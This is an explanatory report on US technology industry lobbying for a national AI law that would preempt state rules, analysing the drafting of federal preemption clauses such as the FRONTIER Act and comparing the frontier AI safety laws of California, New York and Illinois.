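# Industry lobbying for a national AI law in the United States, and the case for federal rules over differing state laws

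## Who makes AI law in the United States, and who lobbies over it

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. It has not set duties specifically for companies that build AI models. State legislatures have been setting those duties, and the technology industry's lobbying groups want Congress to replace the state rules with a single national one. As of early December 2026, Congress has not done so.

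### State law, federal law and the president

States can pass AI laws without federal permission. Each state has a general power to make law for the people within its borders, which covers AI much as it covers employment and consumer sales. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also specify in a statute which kinds of state law it bars.

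AI companies are already subject to generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud and product liability, which bind everyone and do not single out AI. Some lobbyists cite these laws as part of their case. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, told Connecticut legislators that the state's statutes on unfair trade practices and data privacy already covered AI-related risks, so a new AI law would duplicate them.

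State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The subjects range from chatbots that talk to children to the prevention of AI-caused catastrophes, and legislators, including Republicans, introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

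An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot preempt state law, which stays in force until a court or Congress displaces it. But a president can use one to pressure states. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration finds too burdensome. The White House said it would leave alone state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

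Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no sign that they would do so quickly. A bill has to pass both the House and the Senate within the same two-year Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

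Much of the fight concerns a small group of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The state and federal texts at issue define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. Other laws apply to deployers, the far more numerous businesses and agencies that use an AI system someone else built.

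### How a trade association comes to hold a position

Member companies fund a trade association to lobby for positions they share. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* describes the typical work. Staff meet policymakers, write letters and testify at hearings. A federal policy committee meets monthly to review priority bills, members get a weekly report, and company representatives join lobby days in state capitals. The staff argue for "member-endorsed positions", a term that doesn't specify how many members must endorse a position.

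TechNet also reports that it engaged on 775 state bills in 2024 and that its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. That sounds formidable, but most state bills die whoever opposes them. On the 2025 count above, a group that had simply opposed every AI bill in the country would have got its way on about 88 percent of them. (TechNet's bills covered more than AI, and it presumably supported some, so the comparison is loose.)

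An industry association can adopt a consensus position even when a major member objects. In September 2026, Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which had asked Congress to drop three bills on the export of advanced chips from the annual defense bill. Anthropic supported all three. In a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), ITI attributed the departure to its members' "broad consensus position."

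The Chamber of Progress is a center-left group founded by Adam Kovacevich, who formerly ran Google's policy team. Companies contribute money but do not sit on its board or vote on its policies, Kovacevich said in Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). The group also says, in its description in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, that they have no veto. These companies can still stop paying, which puts pressure on the group despite its formal independence.

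A company's memberships are therefore an unreliable guide to its views. Microsoft's *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process* warns against this inference, saying that no group's agenda will match the company's in every area. It also rules out support for groups that spend heavily on working against Microsoft's direct business interests. This suggests that an association's position on AI law is one its large funders can accept, though some may prefer a different one.

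### The associations and their members

Seven associations appear repeatedly in this dispute. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), founded in 1972, represents a broad range of technology and communications firms. It lobbies and runs a litigation center that challenges laws in court, a research center that produces economic studies, and a state policy center. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists people from Google, Amazon and Apple.

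ITI is another broad technology group, whose members include Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. It announced in July 2024 that OpenAI had joined (BSA, 2024), and *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (Chon, 2024) lists Microsoft as an existing member. TechNet's *Our Story* describes the group as a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives, with offices in several state capitals.

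NetChoice has the most openly free-market program of the seven. NetChoice's *About Us* lists limited government among the group's principles and describes many lawsuits against states, including two it brought with CCIA over Florida's and Texas's social media laws. Its general counsel, Cleland (2026), named Amazon, Google and Meta as members in a court declaration against a California social media law. Google and Amazon are also among the Chamber of Progress's backers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

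The last of the seven, the US Chamber of Commerce, is unlike the others because it represents business in general, so its members include far more deployers than developers. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* lists the company's payments to the US Chamber as between $500,000 and $999,999, and its payments to ITI in a lower band that starts at $100,000.

| Association | Whom it represents | Frontier developers on record | Record |
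|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Technology and communications firms | Amazon, Google | CCIA board list, undated |
| ITI | Technology firms | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft; Anthropic until September 2026 | Axios, September 2026; for Microsoft, Microsoft, fiscal 2024 |
| BSA | Makers of business software | Microsoft, OpenAI | Chon, July 2024 |
| TechNet | Technology executives | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | TechNet executive list, April 2025; undated notices for Anthropic and OpenAI |
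| NetChoice | Online businesses | Amazon, Google, Meta | Cleland, undated member list |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology firms, as non-voting partners | Amazon, Google; Meta (then Facebook) at its launch | Bloomberg Government, August 2025; for Meta, Axios, 2021 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Business in general | Microsoft | Microsoft, fiscal 2024 |

The records differ in age and completeness, so a company missing from a row may well be a member. No row names xAI, so the table doesn't show whether it belongs to any of these associations. The memberships overlap, with Google in five of the seven rows and Amazon in four. When several associations sign the same letter, the number of signatures therefore overstates the number of separate interests behind it. The companies also give money to groups outside these seven. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, a list of the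 groups that get the most money from its US policy team, includes state chambers of commerce, universities and the digital rights group Access Now.

The Frontier Model Forum resembles the seven associations but has a different purpose. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced it in July 2023 to research the safety of frontier models and share safety practices. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organization to influence policymaking can count as lobbying, and by that definition safety advice to governments qualifies. But the Forum's stated work is technical, and the seven associations and the companies' own lobbyists run the campaign for a national AI law.

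### What the associations want, and who else is involved

The associations ask Congress for one national AI standard that overrides state laws on the same matters. They call the alternative a patchwork, meaning state laws that differ on the same subject. In May 2026, CCIA's Kyle Sepe asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning in a letter that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

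The White House is the associations' most powerful ally on the principle of a national law. Its legislative framework of March 2026, a set of recommendations with no legal force, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Many state legislators of both parties are on the other side. In Illinois, a bill on frontier developers passed almost unanimously despite the executive order, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent". State attorneys general also have a direct stake, since they enforce many of the laws that Congress might displace.

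Consumer groups and labor unions have mostly opposed preemption. They came out against a bipartisan House draft within two days of its release in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). AI safety groups worry most about catastrophic risk, which in these statutes means roughly mass death or injury or at least $1 billion in damage. One of them objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stronger federal duties might answer that objection, but they might not satisfy a union that wants states to stay free to regulate AI at work.

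The frontier developers are also divided. In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the federal government to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic has split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation.

### Main events, May 2025 to December 2026

- May 22, 2025: The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium, a ban on enforcing state AI laws for that period.
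- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- August 15, 2025: Leading the Future launches as a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, with backing from AI investors and executives.
- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier model safety.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
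- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a second state law on frontier models.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its legislative framework.
- May 7, 2026: CCIA asks Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, which he goes on to sign.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a discussion draft, a bill text for comment, with a three-year bar on state laws that target AI model development.
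- June 14, 2026: The Associated Press reports that Illinois's bill on frontier developers is on the governor's desk.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.
- September 8, 2026: Axios reports Anthropic's departure from ITI.
- September 14, 2026: Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.
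- November 3, 2026: Democrats win a House majority in the midterm elections.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand.
- December 2026: The 119th Congress enters its last weeks without having passed a general AI statute.

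## Moratorium, ceiling and floor: the forms federal preemption can take

The federal texts in that timeline would all displace some state AI law, but how much varies widely, mostly because of a few lines of drafting. The House's 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, while the revision that Trahan outlined in November 2026 might displace very little.

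Federal preemption can take three forms. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress can pass one without writing a federal rule to replace them. Ceiling preemption sets a federal rule and bars states from demanding more on the matters it covers. Floor preemption also sets a federal rule, but it displaces only weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force.

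Suppose federal law gives a company 15 days to report a serious AI incident, and a state requires the report within three. A federal ceiling would make 15 days the deadline everywhere, while a federal floor would still require the company to report to the state within three days. A moratorium would suspend the state's deadline even if there were no federal one.

### Express and implied preemption

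All four texts discussed here preempt expressly, meaning that they specify which state laws must give way. Courts also find preemption that Congress only implied. The simplest case is a conflict in which a company cannot obey both laws. If a federal statute forbade a developer to disclose a security breach during an investigation, and a state required disclosure within 72 hours, the state rule would lose. In obstacle preemption the company could obey both, but the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. (Courts recognize a further kind, field preemption, where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room.)

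Obstacle preemption is hard to predict because a judge has to decide what Congress's purpose was. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued over a car that had no airbag. The federal auto safety statute had a saving clause, the part of a preemption provision that lists the state laws left untouched, and it preserved common-law liability. The Supreme Court still blocked the suit, five to four, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), however, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though the federal regulator had approved the label.

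A saving clause does not guarantee that a state law survives, and a federal AI statute without a preemption clause could still displace some state rules. For now, courts have no such statute to interpret.

### The parts of an express clause

To work out what an express clause does, a reader needs its subject, the state action it bars, its saving clause and its duration. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which supporters of AI preemption often cite as a precedent, is a tidy example. It barred states from imposing taxes on internet access, spared states that already taxed it before a stated date, and ran for three years. (Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016, so a short duration is weak evidence of a short life.)

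Alvarez (2025) thought the precedent was a poor match for the AI moratorium because taxation is a well-defined activity, while "regulating AI" is much less so. She made this argument in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House text covered state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The bill defined automated decision systems to include software that produces a score or recommendation by statistical modeling, a definition that covers a lot of software few people would call AI.

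The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but legislatures could still have passed such laws and waited for it to end. Its saving clause exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, requirements that treated AI the same as comparable technology, and laws with criminal penalties. The moratorium would not have replaced state duties on developers with federal ones.

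Senate rules for budget bills require each provision to affect federal spending or revenue, so senators turned the ban into a condition on $500 million of new money for the federal broadband program. Only states that took a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents argued that the drafting also put money from the program's original $42 billion at risk. Strictly, this is a spending condition rather than preemption, because the state laws remain valid. The Center for American Progress made a similar point about the structure but argued that the practical effect would have been much the same.

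A late compromise between Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also would have exempted several kinds of law, including those on children's online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's likeness, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have undone much of the exemption, because a company could argue that a child-safety law written for AI companions is disproportionate on its face, since it burdens only AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and the Senate struck the whole provision.

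### The June 2026 draft: "specifically regulating the development"

Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, is much more precise. It says that no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

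"Continue in effect" makes clear that the clause covers existing laws. "Specifically" excludes laws that apply to everyone. "Development" means what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. "Any" extends the ban to every AI model, however small.

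The saving clause protects laws of general applicability, remedies under the common law (the judge-made law that includes most injury claims), and state rules for activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. It also protects the powers that the draft gives to states, such as the power of state attorneys general to enforce the new federal duties.

The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, notes that the federal duties on transparency and auditing would expire on the same terms. The preemption, in Section 121, would apply from enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that judges whether their safety measures are adequate. The audits might therefore run for only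 two of the three years in which states could not require their own.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office divides the affected state laws into two groups. It lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all regulate frontier developers, as laws the draft would "federalize", because federal law would impose similar duties. It lists California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, as simply preempted, along with part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. The draft would require transparency reports only from frontier developers, so a small developer that AB 2013 now covers would have no equivalent duty.

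The June draft is therefore a ceiling for frontier models and closer to a three-year moratorium on rules about development for all other models. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that the draft would override laws on "any AI model" without a federal framework to replace them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling", though by a floor he meant the existing state laws rather than a federal minimum.

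### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act: three subjects and the word "new"

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a narrower clause. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops "development" as its subject and lists three "Covered Subject Areas" instead:

- **Risk transparency**: a developer's disclosure of how it handles catastrophic risks, of test results bearing on them, or of a model's characteristics and training where the disclosure relates to those risks.
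- **Third-party auditing**: outside assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risks, including any requirement to get certification or approval before releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting**: reports to government of safety or security incidents "involving an AI model", such as stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a deployed model.

Within these areas, no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The definition of a developer covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but excludes companies that only deploy one.

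Under the saving clause, states keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, rules on the use of AI by deployers and users, laws protecting minors from AI harms, and rules for the states' own purchase and use of AI. The rules on deployers and users must not impose substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The laws protecting minors have no such condition, so a state could apparently tell a developer how to build a chatbot that children use.

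Section 9 has no sunset. It also has no start date, so it would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a safety framework or undergo a compliance audit. During that time, states might be unable to act while federal law required neither. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready", in a statement collected in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin would be a simple fix.

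The bill's tiers also leave gaps. A frontier developer must publish a safety framework only if it is "large", meaning that over three years it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Assessment by an IVO applies only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer that trains a frontier model but falls below these thresholds would have fewer federal duties, and section 9 would stop states from imposing the missing ones. The responsible official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

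The three areas, however, leave out some strong forms of regulation. A state law prohibiting the release of any model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk would require no disclosure, audit or report, so on a plain reading it falls outside all three. A developer would probably argue obstacle preemption, on the ground that Congress had given the decision to halt a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue emergency orders under section 8. On the plain reading, the text in effect bars states from asking for a safety report but lets them ban the model, which is an odd result. State whistleblower protections also fall outside the three areas. That could matter because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* faults the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel of their own.

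### The November revision: a floor without a text

Trahan's November summary calls the new clause "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive only if it is more protective than the bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. Targeted News Service reported that the full text would follow, but Trahan's office had not published it by November 29, so the clause's legal effect is still partly uncertain.

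A federal floor displaces few state rules in practice. If a state's rule is weaker than the federal one, a company that obeys federal law will usually satisfy both, and if the state's rule is stricter, it stands. Which state rules survive therefore depends largely on how the bill defines "more protective". Federal health privacy rules, which also work as a floor, define at some length when a state law counts as "more stringent". An AI statute would need a similar definition, because state and federal rules can each be stricter on different points. For example, a state might set a shorter deadline for incident reports but define an incident more narrowly. Which law applies could then depend on whether a court compares the two point by point or as a whole.

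### Five state rules under the four clauses

The table applies each clause to five kinds of state rule. The first two resemble duties in New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws, which set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The moratorium column uses the text of the House's ten-year moratorium.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | November revision |
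|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Displaced | Displaced, at least mostly | Displaced if passed later; doubtful if already law | Stands if more protective |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Displaced | Doubtful | Displaced if passed later; doubtful if already law | Probably stands |
| AB 2013 training-data summaries | Displaced | Displaced, on the sponsors' account | Probably stands | Probably stands |
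| Companion-chatbot law for minors | Displaced | Stands, unless it dictates training | Stands | Probably stands |
| Product liability suit | Probably stands | Stands | Probably stands | Probably stands |

Under the June draft, a safety framework mostly describes what a developer does before release, so a state law requiring developers to publish one looks like regulation of development. Frameworks also cover matters such as the response to incidents after release, and a state could try to keep that part of its law in force. The state would gain little, since the draft would require much the same framework federally.

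**Incident reports** are the most awkward case for the June draft. Its saving clause protects state rules on activities at or after deployment, so a state could apparently still require a report within 72 hours when a released model goes wrong. But if someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, the same rule would regulate development, and the draft would displace it. Trahan's office listed the New York and Illinois laws as ones the draft would federalize and did not mention this split. A developer might also make a weaker argument, that Congress wanted "uniform Federal oversight", as the draft's findings put it, and that a second deadline is an obstacle to it. This is weaker because the developer could meet both deadlines by sending the state one report within 72 hours and the federal government another within 15 days.

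Under the November floor, whether the state's 72-hour deadline matters depends on the federal deadline. The June draft allowed 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the revision keeps those figures, the state deadline would matter only for ordinary incidents, because it is stricter than the federal one for those and looser for urgent ones.

**Training-data summaries.** The June draft would probably preempt AB 2013, because a summary of training data is clearly a disclosure about development and the sponsors plainly intended the draft to cover it. A defender of the law could argue that it regulates the offering of a product, which the saving clause protects, since developers must post the summary before making a system available. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would not preempt AB 2013, because it covers disclosures about a model's training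 only where they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 has other purposes, such as telling copyright holders and consumers what went into a model.

**Chatbots for minors.** The House moratorium would have suspended a civil law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to act as friends or partners. The five-year compromise might have spared it, provided it did not impose an undue burden. DLA Piper expected the June draft to leave such laws alone because they govern products already on offer. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that regulating a product is harder to separate from regulating model development if a law requires changes to how a model is trained or tested before release. Section 9 mostly avoids this problem because its saving clause names the protection of minors, including self-harm content and age verification.

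**Product liability.** A family that sues a developer over a harmful product relies mainly on common law. The moratorium's bar on enforcing a "law or regulation" probably would not have blocked such a suit. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court read similar words in a boating statute to cover enactments but not common-law claims. The June draft expressly preserves common-law remedies. Section 9 does not, and it also bars any "other requirement", which the Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) can include common-law duties. But product liability is a clear example of generally applicable law, so the first branch of the saving clause should protect it.

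The remaining doubt comes from implied preemption. The saving clauses in both bills say only that "nothing in this section" preempts state law, so the rest of each statute could still conflict with it. A developer could argue that a jury should not find a model defective when a federally licensed IVO has judged its risks acceptable. *Geier* gives that argument some support, but *Wyeth* is probably the closer case, because an IVO's favorable assessment resembles an approved drug label more than a deliberate choice among designs.

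In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes IVOs as immune from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. The FRONTIER Act also gives IVOs broad immunity but would let people sue them in federal court over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, according to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk. Under both proposals, an injured person could still sue the developer.

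### Does "new" spare laws already in force?

Section 9 bars "new substantive obligations" but does not specify what counts as new. In ordinary English, the phrase suggests obligations that states create after the bill becomes law. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes the bill as stopping states from "passing new laws" in the three areas. The drafting history also supports this reading. The June text barred states from continuing existing laws in effect, and the July text dropped those words and added "new". Trahan's office also said that the sponsors had reworked the bill to narrow its preemption.

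But the sponsors' own account of the clause is hard to square with that. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act states that it "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes", and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. The governors of California and New York had signed the first two months before. A clause that spares existing laws would miss its two leading targets. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* likewise promises "a uniform national standard", which the country would not have if California and New York kept their own. (It also promises to "prevent" a patchwork, which does fit a bill that only stops further laws.)

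The verb "enforce" can support either reading. It could be there to cover laws that states had already adopted, since a ban on adopting laws might seem enough if the clause concerned only future ones. Or it could be there only to stop a state from enforcing a forbidden law that it passes anyway.

"New" could also mean additional to the federal duties rather than later in time. A state could then keep or pass a law that repeats the federal requirements, but could not add to them, whatever the date of its statute. New York's 72-hour deadline would be preempted if the federal deadline were longer, but not if the two matched. This reading would reconcile the word with the sponsors' summary and make the provision an ordinary ceiling, but a drafter who meant "additional" could have used that word.

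If "new" does refer to time, section 9 would freeze state law as it stands. California could go on enforcing SB 53, but Ohio could not copy it. Congress made a similar bargain in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, but it wrote the cutoff date into that statute. Section 9 has no date, which would leave courts to decide whether "new" covers an amendment to SB 53, New York rules issued under a statute that predates the federal one, or an existing law's obligations for a company that first crosses a spending threshold after enactment.

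The text seems to slightly favor the survival of existing laws. Courts start from a statute's words and give limited weight to a summary from a sponsor's office, particularly one that repeats the ambiguous word. States can't count on a presumption against preemption to break a tie, since the Supreme Court said in 2016 that it applies none when a statute has an express preemption clause. A developer that lost on the meaning of "new" could still argue that an existing state law obstructs the federal scheme. The sponsors could settle the question by adding a date or naming the laws they mean to displace. The question would matter less under floor preemption, because stricter state laws would survive regardless of when they were passed.

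### Can "development" be separated from "deployment"?

The June draft relies on this line, which is reasonable because a company trains a model once for the whole country, while people in each state feel the effects of its use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not fall neatly on one side. Some require documents or risk assessments before the release of systems that employers will later use in hiring.

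A small firm might fine-tune an existing model to rank job applicants and sell the result to employers. Under the June draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the new version, so a state law requiring the firm to test for racial bias before selling it would regulate development. The draft would displace that law without providing a federal bias test. The state could still forbid employers to use a tool that discriminates, but employers, unlike the firm, usually can't retrain the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) makes this its core objection. It grants that dividing development from use has "some intuitive appeal" but attributes all the core safety work to the developer.

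The objection is a good one, but it can be overstated. Civil rights law would still apply to the employer, who would then have reason to demand a tested product from the firm. The saving clause also covers the "offering" of AI products, so a state could regulate the firm's sales directly, for instance by banning the sale of a hiring tool that discriminates. Under the June draft, then, states could mostly regulate results and not the process that produces them, so they would lose the power to require precautions such as testing before anyone is hurt.

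A state might try to get that power back by banning the sale of any tool that has not passed a bias test. The Supreme Court rejected a similar move in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred California from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs slaughtered in ways it disapproved of. The Court unanimously held that the sales ban was in effect a rule for slaughterhouses. The comparison isn't exact, because the June draft's language on offering AI products is more favorable to states than any saving clause California had, but a state would still risk having its ban struck down.

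The June draft also leaves unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. It defines deploying a model as making it "available for use", without specifying to whom. A developer might run a powerful model inside the company for months before selling access to it. States could regulate that use only if employees count as users, because otherwise the model is still in development, which states may not regulate. The FRONTIER Act settles the question for federal purposes because its definition of deployment requires making a model available to a third party, and it treats internal use separately.

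Section 9 depends much less on the line between developers and deployers because it defines what it preempts by subject. A bias test for a hiring tool has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so a state could require one from the firm that built the tool. The distinction matters only in the saving clause, which preserves state rules for deployers on the condition that they do not impose obligations on developers about training and release. A company might cite that condition against a state's bias test, but that argument should fail. The condition limits what the saving clause protects and does not itself bar any state law, and the test is outside the three areas that Section 9 covers.

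## What counts as a patchwork: the state laws and how far they differ

How much any of these federal clauses would displace depends on what AI laws states have enacted. The word "patchwork" covers three separate complaints about those laws: that there are a great many of them, that laws on the same subject have different requirements, and, most seriously, that a company cannot obey one state's law without breaking another's.

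When two states' laws differ, a company can usually obey both by meeting the stricter rule on each point, though that may be expensive. Complying with both is impossible only if the laws conflict, as they would if one state required developers to publish their full test results on biological weapons and the other made publishing them a crime. The main state laws on AI developers do not seem to conflict in this way.

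### What the bill counts measure

CCIA counted 131 AI laws enacted in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted or enacted by 38 states that year. The counts probably differ because of definitions and cutoff dates. Some counts may include bills that mention AI in only one clause, and "adopted" measures can include resolutions, which are not binding.

Both totals reasonably measure legislative activity, but the number of bills is a poor measure of how much law a company faces. Virginia's SB 384 and Connecticut's SB 5 each count as one law. The Virginia law tells a state commission to study independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and puts no duty on any company. The Connecticut law has 39 sections on subjects from chatbots to layoffs. Its official title, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General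 Assembly, 2026), doesn't mention AI, so a search for AI in bill titles would miss it.

Some laws also appear in the counts more than once. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed and rewrote it in a second statute in 2026. Colorado enacted an AI Act in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, so the state has one law from three enactments.

According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), states have enacted hundreds of AI laws, but most are minor (study committees, school curriculum guidelines) or contain no mandates on developers or deployers. If that proportion held for the 131 laws in CCIA's 2025 figure, at most 65 would impose a duty on anyone who builds or uses AI. Far fewer laws target frontier developers. Three states have general safety laws for them, and Connecticut's SB 5 adds protections for whistleblowers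 at those companies.

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 but narrowed their aims. The Associated Press reported in June that lawmakers had stepped back from broader efforts, such as holding developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them. The year's main additions were Illinois's frontier law, Connecticut's SB 5 and the rewritten laws in New York and Colorado. New York's rewrite brought its law closer to California's, so the frontier laws became more alike even as the number of enactments rose.

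### Three frontier laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 SB 53 is the only one of the three that applies to frontier developers.

The texts share much of their wording. The definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute in a database of AI laws, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three require a large developer to publish a safety framework covering the same ten subjects in the same order. They also require a transparency report with each new frontier model, but let a developer put that information in the system card, a technical document that companies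 often publish at release.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act differed more from California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it defined a large developer by computing power and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version adopted California's revenue test and cut the penalties by 90%.

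| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
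| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident report to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
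| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Federal compliance accepted instead | For incident reports | For incident reports, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if federal law also requires audits |

The largest difference is Illinois's audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer there must hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company followed the statute's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Under the June 2026 federal draft, an independent verification organization (IVO) would also judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate.

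New York and Illinois require ownership statements, which California does not. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. It must also pay a share of the state's costs in running the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file, and the penalty is $1,000 a day. This makes the filing a form of registration. The two states require almost the same information but have set different renewal dates.

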